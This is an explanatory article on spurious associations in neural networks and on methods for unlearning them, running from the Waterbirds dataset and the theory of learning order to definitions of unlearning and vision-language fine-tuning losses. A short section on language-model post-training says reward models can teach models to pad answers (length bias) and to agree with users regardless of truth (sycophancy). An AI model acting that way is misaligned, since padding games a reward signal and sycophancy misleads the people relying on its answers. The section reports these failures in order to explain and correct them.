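# Training neural networks to unlearn spurious associations

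## What a spurious association is and how a network learns one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. A spurious association is a link that the network learns between a feature of its inputs and an answer. The link holds in the training data but does not belong to the task. Researchers also call such links spurious correlations or shortcuts. The standard example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so a network can score well by detecting water, but it will then label a duck in a field as a landbird. In this example, unlearning the association means changing the network or its training data so that the background stops affecting the answer and the network can still tell a duck from a sparrow.

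### Average error and the Waterbirds dataset

In ordinary supervised training each example is a pair, an input x and its correct label y. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, computes for each parameter the direction of change that would lower the loss on that batch, moves each parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats. These updates don't depend on why a feature goes with a label. If water goes with "waterbird" in most examples, tying the label to water lowers the average loss, so SGD can learn that association in the same way it learns to tie the label to webbed feet.

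The bird's body is a core feature because it determines the right answer, while the background is a spurious feature because it only accompanies the answer in the training data. Which features are core or spurious depends on the task. Water would be a core feature for a network that had to recognise lakes.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans and lakes for water, and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) give the count for each combination and call an example aligned when its spurious feature points to the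 right answer and conflicting when it points to the wrong one.

| Group | Training images | Type | Result of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | aligned | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | conflicting | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | conflicting | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | aligned | all right |

A rule that uses only the background gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and fails on all 240 images where the bird and background conflict. Answering "landbird" every time would get 77%. Using the background therefore raises training accuracy by 18 percentage points, and learning what the birds look like can add at most five more. The 56 waterbirds on land are only about 1% of the images over which accuracy is averaged.

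Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and background. A rule that uses only the background has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks land somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way. After one pass through the data it scored 93.8% on average on new images and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to the background-only rule. After 300 passes it classified every training image correctly, including the conflicting ones, yet worst-group accuracy on new images had only reached 60.0%, against an average of 97.3%. Fitting the exceptions is evidently different from dropping the rule, and a network of this size can simply memorise 56 pictures. (These figures depend heavily on the training recipe. Lu and Ji report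 11.8% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training of the same architecture, so numbers from different papers are not directly comparable.)

Text datasets also contain spurious associations. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the training sentences. On one such dataset, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

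### Why the easier feature comes first

Frequency alone does not explain the preference for backgrounds. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a test that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify every input correctly. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped. Larger networks, regularisation, ensembles and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) all gave the same result. Since both features lowered the loss equally well, the learning process must have determined which one the networks used.

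*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a mathematical account of that process. The inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 exactly when the first two values differ. The third value, x₃, equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and conflicts with it in the remaining λ. Neither x₁ nor x₂ helps predict the label without the other, but x₃ does so on its own.

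When a two-layer network is trained with SGD, each hidden unit's weight on x₃ very early takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, and this match makes the weight on x₃ grow exponentially. The network soon classifies the aligned examples with confidence. Those examples then produce almost no loss, so learning slows, and the weights that would pick up the combination of x₁ and x₂ stay small. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and zero on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the core rule if x₃ were absent.

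The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, which is a harsher case than Waterbirds, where it stays at 5%. The evidence for a fixed λ is only preliminary, but it is more hopeful in that it suggests the network eventually learns the core rule. The network also keeps the spurious rule, in a separate set of units. If large networks behave the same way, a model can answer well with its spurious association still intact.

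Another theorem puts a rough threshold on the effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a proof, for networks in a regime where training is close to linear, that the spurious feature is ahead early in training if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

βˢ and βᶜ are the signal strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature goes with the label. If α is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the background would lead unless the bird's shape were at least nine tenths as strong a signal.

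Simplicity may not explain which patterns networks learn first. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then correlations among features, then subtler statistics. Language models likewise start by learning which word tends to follow which. But the paper also offers the possible explanation that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that in natural data these happen to be simple. The digit-and-photograph test is evidence against frequency as the full explanation, because the digits and photographs occurred equally often.

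The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, on digit recognition with a spurious pixel added to the image. SGD did better while the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough. A preference for the dominant feature is therefore harmful only when that feature is spurious.

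The amount of data can shift the balance too, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost D(p), the extra bits that its imperfect predictions waste on each example. With N examples, the network should settle on the rule with the smallest total:

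L(p) + N · D(p)

With little data, most of the total bits go to describing the rule, so the background rule gives the smaller total because it is simpler to describe. The shape rule gives the smaller total once the number of images, N, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it divided by the bits it saves per image. If, to use invented numbers, the shape rule needs 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per image, the changeover comes at 50,000 images.

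But more data does not always stop a network from relying on a spurious feature. If a complicated spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature does, a network given enough data will learn it despite its complexity. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using colour as a simple spurious feature and a bank of small watermark patterns as a complicated one. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one set-up and from digit shape to watermarks in the other. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses entirely separate features, and real networks switched gradually, using both features for a while.

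### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can work out which features are spurious from the inputs and labels of the training data alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features, which can stand for the shape and the colour of a digit. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%.

Suppose that shape determines the label, apart from 25% random noise, and that colour merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Now suppose instead that colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and that shape follows it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Pooled together, the two halves look identical under either supposition:

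| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm that is given only the pooled data has to produce the same output in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues extend this to any such data, because another process with different core features would always have produced the same distribution.

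They also ran the experiment on two datasets, one with shape as the core feature and the other with colour. EIIL, a method that uses an ordinarily trained network to guess hidden groupings in the data, reached 67.2% on new images when shape was core and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the reverse pattern, with 14.5% and 80.1%. Only a method given the true split of the data into its two halves did tolerably on both (66.4% and 84.7%). The split makes it possible to distinguish the core feature from the spurious one, because only the core feature is equally reliable in both halves.

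Every method for removing spurious associations therefore relies on something the training data doesn't provide, such as a label for each image's background or a record of where each example came from. When neither is available, methods usually assume that spurious features are easier to learn, as *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) does explicitly. The evidence on learning order makes this assumption reasonable for backgrounds and textures. It is a poor assumption for Marty and colleagues' watermarks, which are harder to learn than the digits, and a method that relied on it there would suppress the digit.

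### Compositional and non-compositional associations

Some associations are easier to remove in isolation than others, depending on what else supports them. Machine learning has no settled term for this difference, and the closest terms come from linguistics. In *What does memory retrieval leave on the table?*, de Souza, Vegner and colleagues (2025) contrast compositional phrases such as "kick the door", whose meaning follows from the words, with idioms such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning a speaker must store whole. Collocations such as "kick the habit" fall in between. Rambelli (2024), in *Constructions and Compositionality*, argues that no sharp boundary separates stored sequences from productive patterns.

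Applied to neural networks, a working definition of a non-compositional association is a link between two things that the model holds in its own right and that does not follow from what it knows about each. A compositional association does follow from that knowledge. In practice, one can test for a non-compositional association by asking whether the model could lack the link and still know everything it knows about each thing separately.

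If an image network labels a picture "waterbird" because there is a lake in the background, it is using a non-compositional association. It could recognise both lakes and waterbirds perfectly without that association. Describing a picture as "a duck on a lake" is compositional because the description follows from recognising the duck and the lake. Removing the network's ability to make that description would damage its ability to recognise one of them or to combine the two.

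Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from language in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. A model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech. The model has linked a sentence pattern to a subject area, though the meaning of the words doesn't support the link. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned open models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.93 on the familiar wording. Its accuracy was 0.90 when antonyms changed the meaning but kept the pattern, and 0.53 when a paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the pattern. Accuracy fell to 0.24 on complete nonsense with the same pattern, so the model did not rely on the pattern alone.

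In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) show how differently the two kinds of link behave. They taught language models invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. Some models read plain statements of the facts. Others read passages that conveyed them indirectly, so that the two names did not stand out as a pair. Both versions of an eight-billion-parameter model answered direct questions perfectly. On questions that require joining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the model trained on plain statements was right 38.8% of the time and the other 92.5%. Models trained on plain statements were also about as likely to produce "Copperton" after "the capital of Andoria is not" as after "the capital of Andoria is". They had stored a pairing of words, which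 was of little use in reasoning.

The example also shows that a non-compositional link need not be spurious. The fact that Copperton is the capital doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned, but it is true within the exercise. A non-compositional link can be removed by itself, but it is spurious only if it doesn't belong to the task.

The second property matters for unlearning because a model can rebuild a compositional association. *Critique of machine unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about facts. If A and B together imply C, a model that can reason and still holds A and B can derive C again after training has removed it. Removing C permanently would require removing A or B as well, or damaging the model's ability to infer. The link from water to "waterbird" doesn't follow from other facts in this way, so it is a promising target for unlearning.

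### Spurious features in language-model training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes code or declines harmful requests. Incidental patterns in that set can become associations. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "no" to the question "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct total. It could evidently do the sum, and some feature of the question had triggered a habit of rebuttal. In Tülu 3, a model whose developers published its training data, they could often trace such failures to a specific pattern in the data. They also note that an image, such as a bird photograph, has a right label, whereas fine-tuning examples show that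 a behaviour should sometimes occur but rarely show where it should stop, so even the core feature may be poorly defined.

Much fine-tuning uses preference pairs, which contain two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Any feature that is more common among the preferred responses helps to predict the label. If longer responses were preferred more often in the training pairs, the reward model can score longer responses higher, and the language model then learns to pad its answers, a failure called length bias. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, can arise the same way when raters prefer agreement. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the Effective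 Altruism Forum, lists both as failures to which spurious correlations probably contribute.

A spurious feature in the training data does not always harm a model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such features, for example by putting an irrelevant date in the preferred answers but not in the rejected ones. They compared models trained with the feature in 10% of the data to models trained with it in 90%. Accuracy often fell at the higher level, but in some arithmetic tasks it held steady or rose slightly.

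## How removing an association differs from deleting data

The word "unlearning" comes from research on deleting a person's data from a model trained on it. Researchers who work on removing spurious associations have adopted much of that field's vocabulary and some of its techniques, but its definition of success does not apply to their problem.

### Machine unlearning and the retraining standard

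According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". Most early work responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often take this right to also cover models trained on the data, though this is still debated. A model typically learns from thousands of people's data, so discarding the model because one of them asks would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would cost too much. Researchers therefore looked for a cheaper procedure with the same result as retraining without that person's data.

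"The same result" needs a careful definition, because training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Let D be the training set, S the forget set (here, the examples to delete) and D∖S the retain set (all the others). A is the training algorithm, and A(D) is the model it produces from D. An unlearning algorithm U takes that model and modifies it. In the definition that Neel and colleagues gave in 2021, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible parameter values,

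Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The inequalities compare models retrained without S to models that U has modified. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, so nobody can tell from a model's parameters which procedure produced it. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance δ.

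A model can meet this standard and still answer correctly on the deleted examples, because a retrained model may get them right by generalising from similar ones. Feldman's memorisation score measures how much the answer on an example depends on having trained on it:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, after training on D] − Pr[correct on example i, after training on D without i]

Here "correct" means matching the label in the data. If someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model will answer "chair" only if it trained on that photograph, so the score is high. For an ordinary cat photograph among thousands, the score is close to zero, and deleting it properly changes almost nothing in the model.

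### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. They propose the name "untraining" for the problem that the (ε, δ) definition describes, which is to remove the influence of the particular examples in S. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, with S serving only as a sample of it. Let S^full be all the examples in D that show the behaviour. The two goals then have different reference models:

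Untraining: U(A(D), S, D) should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S)

Unlearning: U(A(D), S, D) should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S^full)

A dataset of shapes with many circles and only a few stars illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it could learn about circles from the ones that remain, but it misclassifies the star. For unlearning, the behaviour to remove is "being a circle or a star". The reference model has never seen either shape, so it misclassifies all circles and stars, including those outside the forget set, but classifies the other shapes correctly.

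Algorithms built for untraining can fail at unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which such algorithms succeeded when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples but failed badly when it contained only some of them, a task that required unlearning. Untraining and unlearning also require different tests. A membership inference attack is used to infer whether a given example was in the training data, so it is a sensible check on untraining. But a model could pass it for every example in the forget set and still have the dangerous ability that those examples were meant to represent.

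Deciding which examples belong in S^full can be hard, even for a concept. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character but keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, or could also delete comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours for which a well-defined set of examples exists. They exclude abilities such as edge detection, which a network may learn from many different images.

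### No set of examples contains the association

A spurious association also falls outside that definition, for a somewhat different reason. Lu and Ji describe the target of association unlearning as a learned relation between a label and an attribute, rather than a sample, a class or the attribute itself. In Waterbirds, the link between water and the label "waterbird" exists only in the proportions between the four groups, so no single image is an example of it. Each of the 1,057 pictures of waterbirds on water is correctly labelled, and a network can learn the core feature from it. Deleting any one group changes the proportions without necessarily making them even.

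The obvious candidate for deletion is the group in which water and waterbirds occur together. The counts show what happens:

| Images deleted | Images left | Share of waterbirds on water backgrounds | Share of waterbirds on land backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,795 | 85.2% | 1.6% |
| The 1,057 waterbirds on water | 3,738 | 0% | 1.6% |
| Both aligned groups | 240 | 0% | 100% |
| Both conflicting groups | 4,555 | 100% | 0% |
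| All but 56 from each group | 224 | 50% | 50% |

Without the 1,057 images, water appears only behind landbirds, so it becomes a reliable sign of a landbird. The deletion also leaves just 56 waterbirds in the data, so a network that labeled every image "landbird" would be right on 98.5% of the remaining images. Deleting both aligned groups makes the link perfect in the opposite direction. An algorithm that perfectly met the (ε, δ) standard for any of these forget sets would reproduce the resulting problem.

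Deleting images can break the link between background and label if it makes the groups equal in size. Cutting all four groups to the size of the smallest, 56 images, leaves 224 images, or 4.7% of the data. Less deletion can also work, because the background stops predicting the label once waterbirds are equally common on both backgrounds. Keeping three of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would achieve this, since waterbirds would then be 3 of the 187 images with water backgrounds and 56 of the 3,554 with land backgrounds, both 1.6%. But the network would have only three images from which to learn what a waterbird on water looks like.

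In Lu and Ji's experiments, a model retrained with balanced groups reached 50.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training, but it still misclassified about half of its worst group. Balancing may also leave some trace of the background in the model. *Say My Name* (2024), which describes a tool that names a model's biases, reports mild correlations between the waterbird class and the concepts "coastal" and "sea" in a model trained on a balanced version of the dataset. The correlations were weak enough to suggest that the model relied little on these concepts.

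Treating the association as a concept works no better. A developer could try to make the network unable to detect water, but association unlearning does not require that, and the ability may be useful elsewhere. Removing the concept "waterbird" would destroy what the developer wants to keep. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that trying to remove a class can remove the association by mistake. They told biased networks to forget an entire class, using a standard method that raises the loss on the forget set. The networks lost the background shortcut first. Accuracy rose on images of the supposedly forgotten class that conflicted with the shortcut, and a simple classifier used to detect the spurious feature from the networks' internal features became less accurate.

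In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, 99.5% of the images in the class to be forgotten were aligned with the spurious association. On Waterbirds, the standard method left the network 35% accurate on that class, whereas a network retrained without the class scored zero. Kwon and colleagues' own method estimates which parameters are used for the core feature and which for the spurious one, and updates the two sets differently. It reduced the accuracy to 6.9%. A class and its spurious association evidently depend on at least partly different parameters, which is encouraging for efforts to remove the association and keep the class.

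Association unlearning still needs a reference model, and the natural choice is one trained on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. Waterbirds images are composites, so someone could build such a dataset by pasting each of the 4,795 birds onto both kinds of background. The resulting 9,590 images would break the link completely without losing any birds, and each bird would have a counterfactual example, a copy in which only the background differs. Ordinary photographs come without such copies. There are also other ways to break the link, and a network trained on the 9,590 images would differ from one trained on the balanced subset of 224. Unlike deletion, association unlearning therefore requires someone to choose which dataset sets the standard before the (ε, δ) definition can apply.

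### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are both called unlearning in work on generative AI. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter around the model.

Suppressing an unwanted output may leave the information in the parameters, where it may still affect what the model does, and removing the information may not stop the model from producing the output. For example, developers could delete a phone number from the training data and retrain, and the new model could still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas can generate an image for the prompt "Mickey Mouse", even though the only pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data were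 personal photographs in which the character happens to appear.

Removal in this sense applies to discrete pieces of data, and the only sure way to achieve it is to leave them out of the training set. Bogen and colleagues say that removal cannot target patterns a model has learned across many examples. An association is such a pattern, so by their definitions almost any correction of a trained network, however thorough, would count as suppression.

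For associations, it is more useful to distinguish suppression from removal by what happens inside the network. An association is suppressed when the behaviour no longer shows, and removed when the structure that produced it no longer works. A network could keep a working connection from lakes to "waterbird" while a later adjustment cancels its effect, or it could have no working connection left. Both networks might have the same worst-group accuracy. The difference matters in practice because Lu and Ji were able to restore the shortcut in some corrected networks by amplifying what remained of it.

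Output filters, a common means of suppression, are of little use against spurious associations. A filter can block a phone number because the number itself is the unwanted output. The label "waterbird" is an acceptable output, and it doesn't show whether the network relied on webbed feet or on a lake. A filter that also examined the photograph would have to classify birds better than the network it was checking.

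### Rebuilding a deleted fact

A model that has lost fact C can also recover it by inference if it still knows A and B, and these together imply C. Researchers call this ability to combine known things in new ways compositional generalisation. To prevent the inference, a developer could remove A or B, damage the model's reasoning, or try to train the model to reason normally except when it combines A with B. But networks tend to learn simple functions, and a general rule with one arbitrary exception is not simple. The exception would probably be shallow, and a reworded question or a little more training could get past it. If this is right, isolated facts will become harder to remove as models get better at combining what they know.

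Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made the idea precise. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, ℛ a set of logical rules, and Ω(K, ℛ) everything that follows from K by those rules. If an unlearning method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, ℛ)

One study uses the example of removing the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the removed fact can still be deduced using the study's rules. Removing either of those facts prevents this deduction, so there is usually more than one smallest set of facts to remove. For more than half the facts in the study's invented network of 100 people, a search found between 6 and 17 such sets. The study tested four unlearning methods on four language models,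 all small by current standards. The methods either left the target fact deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts to remove a single one.

Larger and more recent models show a similar trade-off. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. For 100 target facts, they compared removing the targets alone, removing every supporting fact that a search turned up, and removing a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that interrupts every chain leading to the target. With one common unlearning method on Gemma4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, they found:

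| Facts removed | Supporting chains weakened (0 to 1) | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test (0.814 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.778 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.662 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.744 |

When two other methods removed all the supporting facts, the model's scores on the nearby facts and on the reasoning test fell to zero.

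These scores measure whether a model still holds every fact in a chain, not whether it draws the conclusion. They are therefore evidence only that a model could infer the removed target from what remains. The size of the problem also varied with the training method. On Qwen3.5-27B, removing only the targets gave scores between 0.56 and 0.84, so much of the supporting knowledge was lost as a side effect. When Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the same model, removing only the targets gave scores between −0.64 and 0.11. The supporting chains were nearly intact, and in some cases the model had become more confident in them.

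### What the argument implies for associations

The same definitions are easier to satisfy for non-compositional associations, which do not follow from the model's other knowledge. Wang and colleagues require that the model lose confidence in the target and in at least one fact on every supporting chain. If no chain exists, removing the target alone is enough. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the smallest set to remove then contains only the target association.

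How far this applies depends on what else the model has learned. A small image classifier trained only to sort birds has no separate store of facts about where ducks live. A large model also trained on text has learned that ducks spend much of their time on water, so it could reasonably infer that a bird on a lake is probably, though not always, a waterbird. Length bias in reward models is similar. Longer answers are often more complete, and completeness is a real merit, so a model that has learned both things has some grounds for preferring longer answers. An irrelevant date in the preferred answers has no such support. If this argument is right, arbitrary links like the date will be the easiest to remove permanently, while plausible ones may partly return by inference. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested facts, not spurious associations, so this is still a prediction.

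The argument about composition covers only inference, so a network could still relearn a removed link from the original training data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that gradient updates cannot separate the task from what merely correlates with it. If a network has lost the link between water and "waterbird", training it again on the original 4,795 images would therefore favor the link as much as it did the first time.

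Experiments in *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) support this. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is being male, because few of the blond people in the data are men. Retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. Training a new last layer on the biased data, with the other layers kept fixed, gave 42.2%, close to the 43.9% from ordinary training alone. The correction had not changed the earlier layers, so the network had little to relearn.

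They also tested a network in which every layer was trained with a method that concentrates on the worst group. It scored 86.3%, but only 40.7% with a new last layer trained on the biased data in the same way. When the original training included a penalty that pulled the average features of men and women with the same hair colour closer together, the score with a new last layer rose to 64.1%. Training can therefore make a network more resistant to relearning, though here the resistance was partial. Deng and colleagues caution that the new layer's poor score does not prove that the original layer was using the person's sex.

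A network can quickly relearn a concept that has been removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took small language models trained to find names in text and disabled the half of their neurons that responded most strongly to place names. In one model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.915, partly because other neurons that already responded to similar things came to represent the concept. Recognising place names was part of the task, so retraining favoured recovering the concept. Retraining similarly favours recovering a spurious feature if that feature lowers the training loss.

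Later data can also help the developer. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that changing how strongly a feature correlates with the label in the fine-tuning data can correct a spurious correlation that an image model learned in pretraining, while keeping most of the accuracy gained from pretraining. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that, in language models that predict people's occupations from biographies, the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained more of the final model's gender bias than the model's bias before fine-tuning did. A developer who removes an association and then continues training therefore has to keep it out of the later data too.

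## Fine-tuning on examples to keep and examples to forget

No group of training images contains the association, but a developer can create images that trigger it and use them as the forget set. For example, if a model detects a boat in a photograph of an empty harbour, it has probably inferred the boat from the water, and further training can make that answer less likely. The retain set contains images for which the model should base its answer on the object itself.

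*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this idea in a method called PURGE. Vision-language models take an image and a text and reply in text. They often hallucinate objects, reporting things the picture does not show, partly because those things usually appear against a similar background. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, had already used unlearning against such hallucinations by making phrases about absent objects less likely in captions. PURGE also separates the object from its background when it builds the two sets. Its training questions have the form "Is there a boat in the image?" and cover the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each run uses about 8,000 examples to keep and 8,000 to forget.

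### Three ways to build the two sets

PURGE-D blanks out the background of each image in the retain set and the object in each image in the forget set. This requires an outline of every object, which COCO provides. However, the hole keeps the object's shape, so a model could learn to answer "no" to boat-shaped holes and still treat a harbour as evidence of a boat. A variant that uses inpainting to fill the hole with plausible scenery did better. After training on the filled images, one model mentioned an object that wasn't there in 16.6% of its captions, compared with 24.8% after training on images with holes.

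PURGE-H sorts examples by whether the model answers them correctly. It asks the model the same question about the original photograph and about a copy from which inpainting has removed the object. Correct answers go into the retain set and wrong ones into the forget set. This finds the particular model's mistakes, but not all of them come from spurious associations. The forget set includes objects that the model missed, and a model can miss a spoon simply because it is small. Failed edits do more harm, because if a boat is still visible in the edited copy, a correct "yes" counts as a hallucination, and training then teaches the model to answer "no" when a boat is visible.

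PURGE-M sorts unedited photographs by object and background cue, giving the same four combinations as in Waterbirds. For each object, GPT-4 proposes nine things that often accompany it, a detector scores every photograph for each one, and the procedure picks the cue that most affects the model's answers. If the cue for boats is water, photographs of boats without water form the retain set, and photographs of water without boats form the forget set. Both sets contain conflicting examples, and the aligned combinations are used only for evaluation. PURGE-M can miss any cue that GPT-4 does not propose, and because it picks one cue per object, an association with a second cue may remain.

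PURGE's developers checked 5,000 images of each kind with a detector that had played no part in building the sets:

| Version | Keep | Forget | Time to build on two H100 processors | Images that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE-D (masking) | Object without background | Background without object | 4 h 20 min | 1.2% of keep, 7.0% of forget |
| PURGE-H | Correct answers | Wrong answers | 9 h 56 min | 2.9% of originals, 19.9% of edited copies |
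| PURGE-M | Object without cue | Cue without object | 16 h 55 min | 9.3% of keep, 7.8% of forget |

By this measure, about one in five edited copies in PURGE-H still showed the object. Yet the developers checked a random tenth of the data by hand and found no errors. Either the detector also relies on surroundings to identify objects, or the human review was too lenient.

### Three losses for forgetting

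All three versions minimise a joint loss:

L = L_retain + λ · L_forget

The first part protects the model's answers on the retain set, the second makes the unwanted answers on the forget set less likely, and λ sets the balance between them. PURGE-D adds a third term that rewards the answer "no" on images without the object.

The simplest form is gradient ascent, so called because its second term climbs the loss that ordinary training descends:

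L_GA = −E_r[log P(y_r)] + λ · E_f[log P(y_f)]

E_r and E_f are averages over the retain and forget sets, P is the probability that the model gives an answer, y_r is an answer to keep, and y_f is an answer to forget. Because log P(y_f) can fall without limit, the second term has no minimum at which training would stop.

KL-regularised forgetting replaces the retain term with a penalty for moving away from the original model, P₀:

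L_KL = λ · E_f[log P(y_f)] + β · E_r[KL(P ‖ P₀)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A KL penalty on the retain set preserves the model's original answers there, including the wrong ones.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, devised the third form, NPO. They took a loss designed for preference pairs and dropped the preferred response, which leaves only a response to avoid. In PURGE it becomes

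L_NPO = −E_r[log P(y_r)] + (2λ/β) · E_f[log(1 + (P(y_f)/P₀(y_f))^β)]

The gradient shows how this differs from gradient ascent. Both push log P(y_f) down, but NPO multiplies the push on each example by a weight that depends on r, the answer's current probability divided by its original probability:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. If β is 1 and the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, w is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. NPO's push is then less than a fifth of its starting strength, while gradient ascent's push on the log-probability is unchanged.

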